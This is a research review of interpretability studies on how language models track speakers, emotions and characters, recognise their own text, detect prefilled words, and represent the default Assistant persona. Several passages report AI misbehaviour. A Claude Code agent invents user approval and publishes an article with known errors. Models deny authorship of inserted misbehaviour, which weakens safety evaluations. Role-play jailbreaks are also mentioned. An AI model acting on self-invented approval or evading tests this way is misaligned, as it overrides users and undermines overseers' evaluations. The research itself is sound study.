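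Researchers measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message, at the colon before the reply and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Activations in the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those at the colon, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from the colon would explain about 76% of the variation in the reply, compared with about 35% from the end of the user's message. By the colon, the model has largely switched from representing the user's emotion to representing the tone of its own reply.

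Eight messages is a small sample, and the colon is also closer to the reply, which may explain part of its advantage. Style can override tags, so a stronger test would change only the label before the reply.

Activations during the user's turn do not always reflect the user's emotion either. In another test, a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even during the user's message. The dose was dangerous, but the user was not terrified. The label "present speaker" is therefore approximate, and Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as tracking the emotion most relevant to predicting the next words.

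### Recovering a character's state

A model seems to recover a character's emotion when the text refers to that character again. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a statement that mentioned both people again. In a passage where Bob is furious and Carla is calm, a later "her" refers to Carla but expresses no emotion by itself. The calm vector has a low value at this word in the early layers and rises in later layers, while the vector for Bob's anger stays low.

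A model might also represent each character's emotion at every token. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues created dialogues in which a character showed an emotion, hid it, or had no reason to express it because they were discussing a neutral topic, writing a story or talking about others. They trained a linear classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. On dialogues it had not seen, the classifier was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing.

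This looked promising, but accuracy was lowest for neutral topics, where the text offered few clues and a constant record would have been most useful. The classifier responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the synthetic dialogues. A constant record could still exist in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

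They suggest that the model may instead store the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. At each token, attention computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's value vector it brings forward. Bob's anger could therefore remain stored near the word "furious" until the text mentions him again.

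Sofroniew and colleagues studied one property, emotion, in one model. Research on other models suggests that they handle other properties similarly.

### Linking facts to characters

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts about where people live. In one, Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model must link Bob to Thailand and not to France. They found that LLaMA, in a version with about 30 billion parameters, marks the members of each pair with matching vectors, called binding IDs:

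activation for Bob ≈ vector for "Bob" + marker for a person in pair 2

activation for Thailand ≈ vector for "Thailand" + marker for a country in pair 2

When Feng and Steinhardt swapped only the countries' markers, accuracy fell from 99–100% to 0–3%, as expected if the model now linked Bob to France. When they also swapped the people's markers, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors had almost no effect. Binding IDs appeared in every sufficiently large model they examined from two families, although one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

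Because the marker depends on a pair's order in the text, it can work less well when there are many pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in tests of nine models on ten tasks, retrieval by order worked well for entities near the beginning or end of the context but became unreliable in the middle. There, the models needed other mechanisms with sharper signals.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process for what characters believe. In a story like theirs, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the answer is "coffee". If it is what she believes the bottle contains, the answer is "unknown". Llama 3 70B finds the first answer in four steps:

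1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry markers for "first", and those for Carla and the cup carry markers for "second".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token for "coffee" carries copies of Carla's and the cup's markers, along with a marker for "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their markers reach the last token before the answer. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the marker for "second drink".
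4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this marker to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this retrieval a lookback. To check that the model first retrieves a marker and only later the word, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activation at the last token before the answer from this story into the same place in the original story. This should change the answer to "tea" if the activation contained the word, or to "beer", the first drink in the original story, if it contained only a marker for "first drink". With activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. After layer 56, it answered "tea". This result is hard to explain unless the earlier activation contained a reference to a drink and not the drink's name.

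The model uses another lookback when one character can see what the other does. Prakash and colleagues took a story which says that Carla cannot observe Bob, and replaced the activations for that sentence with those from a version in which she can. The model's answer about the bottle changed from "unknown" to the drink Bob had poured. They think the model retrieves Bob's marker and adds what he knows to what Carla knows, but they could not determine exactly what it retrieves because their stories had only two characters.

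The experiments used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds on those but don't explain its failures on harder ones. Carla's calm returns at the word "her", which would fit the same mechanism, although the emotion vectors alone don't show which earlier tokens supplied it.

### Three or more speakers

Once Dana joins a conversation between Bob and Carla, "the other speaker" could mean either of two people, so the directions found in two-party dialogues are no longer enough to identify whose emotion is whose. Binding could in principle keep all three apart. The evidence on larger groups is mostly about behaviour, which involves several abilities. *MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes choosing who speaks next, writing suitable content, and matching that content to the speaker.

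*TIDES* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing the next speaker in meetings of real university project teams with three to five members. The models saw five turns at a time, and the two test teams were not in the training data.

| Method | Correct next speaker |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 30% |
| Whoever most often follows the current speaker | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
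| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on the meetings | 65% |
| The same, trained and tested without the words spoken | 66% |

The last version received only the order of speakers, each member's role in the team and the team's stage of development, yet it did as well as the version that was given what people said. Adding the roles and stages to the text had improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so the order of speakers probably supplied most of the useful information. A model can therefore predict the next speaker fairly well without learning what distinguishes one person from another.

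Picking the right speaker and writing convincingly as that person are different tasks. When the models wrote the next turn, fine-tuned Gemma picked the right speaker 49% of the time, compared with 14% for the original model. Yet human judges who expressed a preference chose the original model's text more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's, and they rated its speakers as more consistent. However, the judges did not know the teams and may have found the project language in the fine-tuned model's output unfamiliar.

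Speaker labels on earlier lines help a model work out who said the next one. Ribeiro, Coheur and Carvalho (2025), in *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to attribute unlabeled lines from the sitcom *Friends* to one of six main characters or to "other". The model was right 41% of the time when the preceding lines had no speaker labels and 71% when they did.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the labels help the model learn how each character talks. Their results for different amounts of context suggest that much of the gain comes more simply from turn-taking. Accuracy was 27% with no preceding lines, 37% with one labelled line and 68% with two, then barely rose with more. People often alternate turns in a conversation, so the speaker two lines back is a good guess for the current one. With labels, the model can use this pattern without recognising anyone's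 style. The model got short lines wrong more often than long ones, since many short lines are generic replies that almost any character could give.

Familiar names can also make a model look better at tracking speakers than it is. In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash video, sound and transcripts from four television series. It identified the speaker of 79% of lines when it had the characters' names, but only 14% when random letters replaced them. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on what it had memorised about the shows. The model was also asked which earlier line each line replied to, and its score hardly changed, at 90% with names and 88% with letters. But a rule that linked every line to the one before it scored 93%, so a model could do well on this task without keeping track of the speakers.

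## Can a model tell which words are its own?

A model that knows which role or character is speaking may still not know who wrote the line, because developers can insert text into the assistant's turn (called a prefill) and users can quote the model's replies. It would help if the model could recognise its own writing out of context, for example when someone shows it a paragraph and asks whether it wrote it. It would also help if the model could notice a prefill during a conversation.

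A model has no memory of writing a text, but its predictions may help it tell whether it did. If it gives most of the tokens a high probability as it reads them, it could well be the author.

### More certain about its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next token while they read different texts. Their measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

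Here p is the probability of one possible next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is measured in nats, and it is zero when the model gives one token all of the probability. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats, and if it gives four tokens 25% each, the entropy is 1.39 nats.

Five post-trained models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed in the assistant role. Every model's predictions had the lowest average entropy on its own answers. Qwen's, for example, had lower entropy on Qwen's answers than on Llama's, so the result can't be explained by Llama's answers being more predictable for every model.

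The effect comes from post-training. OLMo-3 32B has public versions from each stage of its training, and G. and Lindsey had each version read its own text. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models'. After training on example dialogues, the model was more certain about its own text in the assistant role, but less certain about it in the user role or without tags. After a later stage of training on preferences between replies, it was more certain about its own text in all three formats. This difference in certainty also increased with model size, from close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

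When all five models took on the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist, each was still most certain about its own text. In another test, Llama wrote text under one of eight personas, then read it under the same persona or a different one. Its entropy was lowest when the two personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. So a model reading as a scientist is less certain about a pirate's words, even if it wrote them.

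Part of the explanation is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. When a model draws tokens from its own probabilities, their average surprise equals the entropy, so its own text should hold few shocks. G. and Lindsey added likely and unlikely tokens to a text and found that the entropy changed roughly as follows:

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

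H and H′ are the entropy before and after the new token, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less certain about what follows. β is the change in entropy when the token is exactly as surprising as expected (S equals H). It was close to zero for web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where the model became more certain even after such a token. Steering the model along its internal direction for surprise also changed its entropy.

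G. and Lindsey call the low entropy "implicit recognition", which may be too strong a term. β depended on the chat format, not on who wrote the text. The base model's entropy also falls after a run of unsurprising tokens, so some of the effect could come from familiarity, without the model keeping any record of who wrote the text.

### What the Assistant claims to have written

A companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written a one-sentence summary of a news article. The model gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for summaries by people. But the probability was about as high for its base model's summaries, so the model seems to recognise text that it could have written. It denied writing famous passages that it had memorised, even though its entropy on them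 was very low, so low entropy is not enough for the model to identify a text as its own.

G. then had the model summarise 30 articles under each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon, and asked the default Assistant whether it had written the results. The study compared these claims with two other quantities. One is the persona's distance from the Assistant, measured between the model's average activations under the two prompts. The other is the entropy gap:

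entropy gap = H(persona's text, read as the Assistant) − H(persona's text, read as the persona)

For example, if the model's average entropy on a pirate's summary is 1.5 nats when it reads the summary as the Assistant and 0.6 nats when it reads as the pirate, the gap is 0.9 nats.

| Quantities compared across the 22 personas | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The Assistant's rate of claiming the persona's text, and the persona's distance from the Assistant | −0.88 |
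| The Assistant's rate of claiming the persona's text, and the entropy gap | −0.81 |
| The persona's distance from the Assistant, and the entropy gap | +0.66 |

The first row means that the Assistant is less likely to claim a persona's text as its own the further that persona is from the Assistant. In a smaller set of ten personas, the probability of a claim ran from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate. Llama wrote all of these summaries, so the Assistant was right to disown the pirate's as another character's text, even though the same model had produced it. The correlations are therefore evidence that the model recognises the Assistant's voice, not that it recognises its own output.

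G. also asked the model the question while it spoke as each persona. As the pirate, it claimed to have written the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with probability only 0.30. For personas far from the Assistant, the best predictor of a claim was how much more certain the model was about the text as that persona than as the Assistant. This comparison predicted little for personas close to the Assistant. When G. replaced the Assistant in the comparison with each of the 22 other personas, the Assistant remained among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive personas. G. speculates that the model weighs whether its current persona or the Assistant wrote the text.

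### Why other tests find almost nothing

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected texts by ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to pick the author from a list of all ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four of the ten models ever named themselves, and one of them, GPT-4.1, named itself every time, whoever the author was.

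Bai and colleagues also asked each model whether it had written a given text. A tenth of the texts were its own, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on the longer ones.

A model can have an accuracy below 90% and still have some ability to recognize its own texts. For example, a model that claimed half of its own texts and a tenth of the others would be right 86% of the time, although it would be five times as likely to claim its own. The F1 score is more informative here because it combines the share of a model's claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it claims. The model in this example would have an F1 score of 42%, and one that claimed every text would have 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%, so any ability they showed was slight.

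Text length probably does not explain the disagreement. Llama did well on single sentences in G.'s study, and the models Bai and colleagues tested did worse on longer texts. Some of that decline came from a change in how readily models answered "yes". Gemini mostly answered "no" to the short texts and "yes" to the long ones. However, a difference in length between two candidate texts can be a useful cue. In earlier work on Llama 3 8B, recognition declined when researchers made the lengths equal.

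The task itself matters more, because to pick itself from a list, a model must recognise its own name as well as its writing. GPT-5 sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name on the grounds that OpenAI had not released such a model. In the yes-or-no task, it sometimes chose "no" to avoid claiming authorship without certainty. Telling the models which ten candidates were possible hardly improved the results, so not knowing the candidates was not the main problem.

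St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested directly how the task affects accuracy in 21 models. They either showed a model two answers to the same request and asked which was its own, or showed it one answer and asked whether the model had written it. In the second case, they told the model that half of the answers were its own. The table gives estimated accuracy for some of the models when the other author has the same rating on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. Chance is 50%.

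| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging one text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

A researcher who tested only Qwen could therefore report strong recognition or none, depending on the question. The result also depends on the model and the kind of text. With pairs of summaries, Qwen's accuracy averaged about 95% across all the other authors.

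The equal ratings in the table matter because models tend to claim whichever text they consider better. St. Amand and colleagues asked the models in separate trials which of two texts was better and which was their own, and the two sets of answers were closely related. When a model had to pick its own text from a pair, a lead of 100 rating points over the other author, enough to win about 64% of votes, raised its accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Strong models therefore seem good at recognising themselves when researchers pair their text with a weak model's. The same habit may explain the answers in the ten-model study, where several models' written reasoning linked high-quality text with GPT and Claude.

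The studies also differ in who wrote the other texts. In G.'s study, Llama rejected human writing almost perfectly, while Bai and colleagues used text from nine other chatbots. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a linear probe to tell Llama-3.1-8B's news summaries from those of BBC journalists. The probe's AUC was 99% even when the model saw the summary without the article. A score based on the probability the model assigned to the text had an AUC of 48%, no better than guessing. The activations clearly contain information that separates the two sets of summaries, but the probe may detect machine writing in general, since Ardoin and colleagues did not test it on other models' summaries in this task.

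The studies are therefore compatible. Some models recognise their own text better than chance under favourable conditions, but most cannot reliably distinguish it from text by similar chatbots. The ability is also easy to train. After fine-tuning on a small set of examples, three models improved in formats and subjects that the examples did not cover. Two of them then tended to rank their own answers higher when acting as judges.

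### Noticing inserted words

Models were worst at recognizing their own writing when St. Amand and colleagues placed a single text in an earlier assistant turn, the format closest to a real conversation. Every model they tested this way had an estimated accuracy within 5 percentage points of chance. But the texts were plausible answers to the user's request, and a word that makes no sense in context should be easier to notice.

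In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and reply with the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. In other trials, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the sentence, before the reply. The model then said more often that it had meant the word, and made up reasons why it had come to mind.

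As a control, Lindsey added the vector for a different word. Adding the right vector only after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the answer depends on the model's activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against an earlier intention. A simpler explanation is that the vector makes "bread" seem to fit the sentence, and the model judges only whether it fits. Lindsey tested nine Claude models and found the strongest effect in Opus 4 and 4.1, but stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable.

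G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and describe it, started its reply with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had written the beginning. It said yes, with a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. They then replaced the key and value vectors stored at the user's message, which attention uses to retrieve earlier information, with those from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis. The probability of a yes fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, putting in the vectors from the haggis prompt could make it say that someone else had started the reply.

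The replacement worked even after the model had finished its description, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the change along the directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the verdict, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. Explicit detection of a prefill therefore uses a different mechanism from the drop in entropy. But it may not involve a stored intention, because the new vectors also encode a different question, and the model could just be checking whether the reply answers it.

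In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice more natural insertions. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had written all of the assistant's text.

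Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its average accuracy across altered and unaltered conversations was 55% to 68%, among the better results of the eight models tested. These rates are a lower bound, because the model had to answer without reasoning. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

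Models often went back to their usual preference without reporting anything wrong. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases, and in 4% it identified the insertion but went along with it. When the insertion was the start of the answer, the figures were 12% and 28%. Wang and colleagues found that identifying an insertion and following it depended on different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to call it foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended most on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. A model that returns to its usual answer may therefore just be expressing a stable preference, without having noticed the insertion.

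This affects safety tests in which researchers insert bad behaviour into the assistant's turns to see whether the model continues it. When asked about such conversations, Opus 4.5 denied writing the assistant's turns in 88% of them. If the model behaves well because it recognises that the earlier actions are not its own, the test is weak evidence of how it would continue after its own misbehaviour. There is no control for the 88% figure, because researchers could not easily get the model to produce comparable misbehaviour. The model might deny writing any text in which an assistant behaves badly, even text it did write.

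In ordinary programming tasks, some models were more likely to label work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered "not me", whoever the author was. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages. Models rarely detected substituted text without being asked about it. When Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant turn and asked the model to continue, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6, of the 14 models tested, ever mentioned the change.

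### The Claude Code reports

A model can also make the opposite error and attribute its own words to someone else. In January 2026, the programmer Gareth Dwyer reported two cases in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*. In one, Dwyer had asked Claude to preview an article and list the five worst errors. Claude listed them and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the other case, Claude asked whether to repeat a search for flights, then answered as if it were the user, saying that the results were enough.

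In April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other users. In one, Claude gave the instruction "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an AI processor) and attributed it to the user. In another, it asked whether to save its progress in the project's history and treated its own question as approval. These are anecdotes, mostly screenshots, and they do not show how common the problem is.

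Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model, which assembles the transcript and labels each message. A fault there could label Claude's words as the user's, and Claude would then have read the labels correctly when it insisted that the user had said them. After the April article spread, readers questioned this explanation because people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. Dwyer added their doubts to the article, along with the observation that the mistake seems to happen when a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can process.

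The model could make this mistake even if the labels are correct. It could write a sentence in the user's style before ending its own turn, then later attribute that sentence to the user because it relies on style rather than role. This would be role confusion, which Ye and colleagues measured in models with public weights. Incorrect labels and role confusion could also occur together. The exact input sent to the model would help identify the cause because, unlike screenshots of the conversation, it would show which role contained the disputed sentence.

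Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on Dwyer's reports. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a wider set of complaints from spring 2026 to three changes: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write more briefly. It does not mention messages attributed to the wrong speaker. The deleted reasoning made Claude forgetful and might have made such mistakes more likely in the spring, but the first of the three changes came on 4 March, so none of them can explain what Dwyer saw in January.

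## Is the default assistant represented differently from other characters?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses much the same emotion directions for the Assistant as for anyone else in a dialogue, but Llama can distinguish the Assistant's summaries from a pirate's. A model's activations presumably differ in some way when the character is the Assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for this difference by averaging activations over whole responses and comparing the Assistant with hundreds of other characters. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead broke activations down into sparse autoencoder features and compared the Assistant's features with those of roles it plays and characters in stories it writes.

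### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues worked with three chat models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They mapped the characters in each model in four steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 characters, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They gave each character five system prompts that told the model to act as it.
2. They put the same 240 questions to every character, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses per character.
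3. Another language model judged whether each response played the character fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that did not play the character. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the others, keeping full and partial role-play separate. Each character had up to two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.
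4. They used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the vectors.

Principal component analysis treats each vector as a point and finds the straight line along which the points spread out most. This line is the first component. The second is the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Suppose four characters sit at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their squared distances from the centre add up to 20. The first component is the horizontal line, which accounts for 18 of that, or 90% of the variance.

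The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, but just 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama accounted for 70% of the variance. These components describe how characters' average activations differ. Across 18,777 ordinary chat replies, they explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

### The Assistant at one edge

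The first component ran from characters such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant to characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan. The characters lined up along it in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between each pair of models. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal characters to systematic ones.

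Lu and colleagues then located the default Assistant on the map, using its answers to the same 240 questions with either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They had left these answers out when computing the components. On the first component, the Assistant's distance from the nearer end was 3% of the characters' range. On the next nine, that distance was between 27% and 50%, where 50% is the exact middle.

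The Assistant is therefore extreme in one respect and unremarkable in the others. Some other characters are similar to it, and the "generalist" was among the most similar in all three models. The traits the Assistant most resembled differed by model: calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and patient and diplomatic in Llama.

To measure how close a model is to its default, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

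Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the other characters' vectors

This analysis used only the vectors from full role-play. A response's position on the axis is its average activation projected onto the axis, so a higher number means a more Assistant-like response.

Such an axis, computed for any character, would separate that character from the average by construction. But the Assistant's axis also lies close to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. This suggests that these characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

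However, the vectors used to find the components included some from partial role-play, in which the model still identified as an AI. This may have made the first component align more closely with the Assistant. A second map, built from 240 traits instead of characters, gives some independent support. Its main component separated traits expected of the Assistant, such as conscientious and calm, from traits such as flippant and bitter.

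### Other casts and other languages

Any map of this kind depends on which characters it includes. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the axis in Qwen3-32B from a random 30 of the characters and 50 of the questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original, about the same as the similarity between two of their own runs (0.969). The axis therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual characters, but sampling from the same list is a much easier test than using a different list.

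Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, asked the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues but used a different list of roles. They divided their 75 roles into five levels of social scale, from individuals, such as a worried parent, through community organizers and hospital administrators to the president of the World Bank. In Qwen3-8B, the first component accounted for 53% of the variance and closely matched the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles (cosine similarity 0.97). The default Assistant was near the third level in this model and near the fourth in Llama-3.1-8B, so it was no longer at an extreme.

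The direction for social scale was also quite different from the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of 0.23 in Qwen and 0.35 in Llama. A list of personas without ghosts and bards has less of the variation that put the Assistant at the edge of the first map. Model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. *The Granularity Axis* used smaller models, but social scale also dominated in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) uses another set of personas and interprets the first component in two small models as how tightly a persona constrains behaviour.

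Lu and colleagues found that, even with their own list of characters, the first component did not clearly pick out the Assistant in Llama 3.1 70B. They recommend using the difference between averages instead, because it separates the Assistant whatever the first component represents. There is therefore good evidence that a direction separates the default Assistant from role-play, but whether it is the main way characters differ depends on the list.

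The direction also varies with language. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and averaged 0.743. Noise cannot explain the Swahili result, since two independent runs in Swahili agreed at 0.886. Languages that were more common on the web generally had axes closer to the English one.

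The Chinese axis was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one, yet the Assistant and the other characters were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest the Chinese Assistant may have an additional component, perhaps linked to following rules on politically sensitive topics. They could not check this without the training data, and nobody had validated the machine translations of their prompts.

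Another technique identifies the words that a direction makes a model more likely to produce. In 26 languages, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies", so most of the axes still related to giving assistance. Qwen seems to have a family of related Assistant representations rather than a single one shared by every language.

### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects what a model writes, Lu and colleagues gave the model one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. An unsteered model often plays these roles while still calling itself an AI. They asked it questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" while moving its activations along the axis at every token.

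As the steering away from the Assistant grew stronger, all three models gave up their AI identity more often. The table gives typical replies.

| Model, role and question | Without steering | Steered away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, an economist asked where it came from | A language model developed by Alibaba | Born in São Paulo |
| Gemma, a judge asked who it is | An AI called Judge LawBot | "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft" |
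| Llama, a planner asked its name | Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner | Ka'zion, a name received from the cosmos |

When steered, Qwen mostly invented human lives for itself, Gemma more often took on non-human identities, and Llama did each about equally often. Llama used a human name in the planner role even before steering, so in some roles there was less of an AI identity for steering to remove.

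With very strong steering, the replies often became mystical and theatrical, whatever the role. Llama, playing an engineer, described itself as a weaver in a grand tapestry. The axis comes from the average of hundreds of characters, and Anthropic suggests that this voice may be what they have in common at the extreme. But the voice may reflect the strength of the steering more than any character the model would normally write. Moderate steering is better evidence that the direction affects whether a model takes on a role. Steering towards the Assistant makes models less likely to do so and also weakens role-play jailbreaks.

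### The axis before post-training

Post-training creates the default Assistant, but the axis could build on something a base model already has. Lu and colleagues tested this by steering the base models of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from their post-trained versions. A base model has no default Assistant, so they had each model complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening and steering strength.

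Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers more likely to be therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less likely to have a spiritual or religious purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Other traits changed differently in the two models, with Gemma's speakers mentioning fewer outgoing and anxious traits and Llama's mentioning fewer creative and curious ones.

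Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This fits the persona selection model. It also makes the complaint that developers left the Assistant underspecified somewhat more concrete, since part of what they left out seems to have come from consultant and therapist characters.

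The first three components of the character map for Gemma's base model had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both maps came from the same responses, which the post-trained model had written. The base model evidently represents a bard's answers differently from a consultant's, but it might not have produced the same range of characters itself.

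*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four persona directions through the training of OLMo-3 and could extract them after about 0.22% of the training tokens. Directions from early versions of the model could still steer its post-trained version. The model therefore develops some of the mechanisms for writing as different characters long before anyone trains it to be the Assistant.

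### Finding the features of a speaker

An average over a whole response cannot show which parts of it a character shares with the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues looked for these parts in Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters. They collected 42,500 short samples in three settings:

- In the Assistant setting, the model replied as itself to a user who expressed an emotion.
- In the role-play setting, a system prompt made it Jamy, a janitor in a CD shop; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog named Poppy.
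- In the story setting, it wrote a story in which a character expressed an emotion.

Danilov and colleagues recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34. They did this at the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, where a model prepares its reply, and at the words "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. About 12,000 to 31,000 features were active at each layer, and they narrowed these down with a series of filters.

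They first removed features that appeared too rarely, then features that were about equally common across six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and stories). To find the second group, they computed the entropy of each feature's spread over the categories and divided it by ln 6, the highest possible value. A feature that is equally common in all six scores 1, and they discarded anything above 0.95. A feature that is equally common in the Assistant and the four personas but absent from stories scores 0.90, so it stays.

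The next filter removed features that depended on exact wording. For example, a role-play feature had to stay active when "You are" became "You're" or "Respond as". Finally, Danilov and colleagues steered the model with each remaining feature, generated 72 responses to a fixed set of prompts, and had another language model describe the effect. They kept only features with a consistent effect, which left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

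### What a role keeps and a story character lacks

Danilov and colleagues counted a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any setting.

| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and role-play | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Role-play and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

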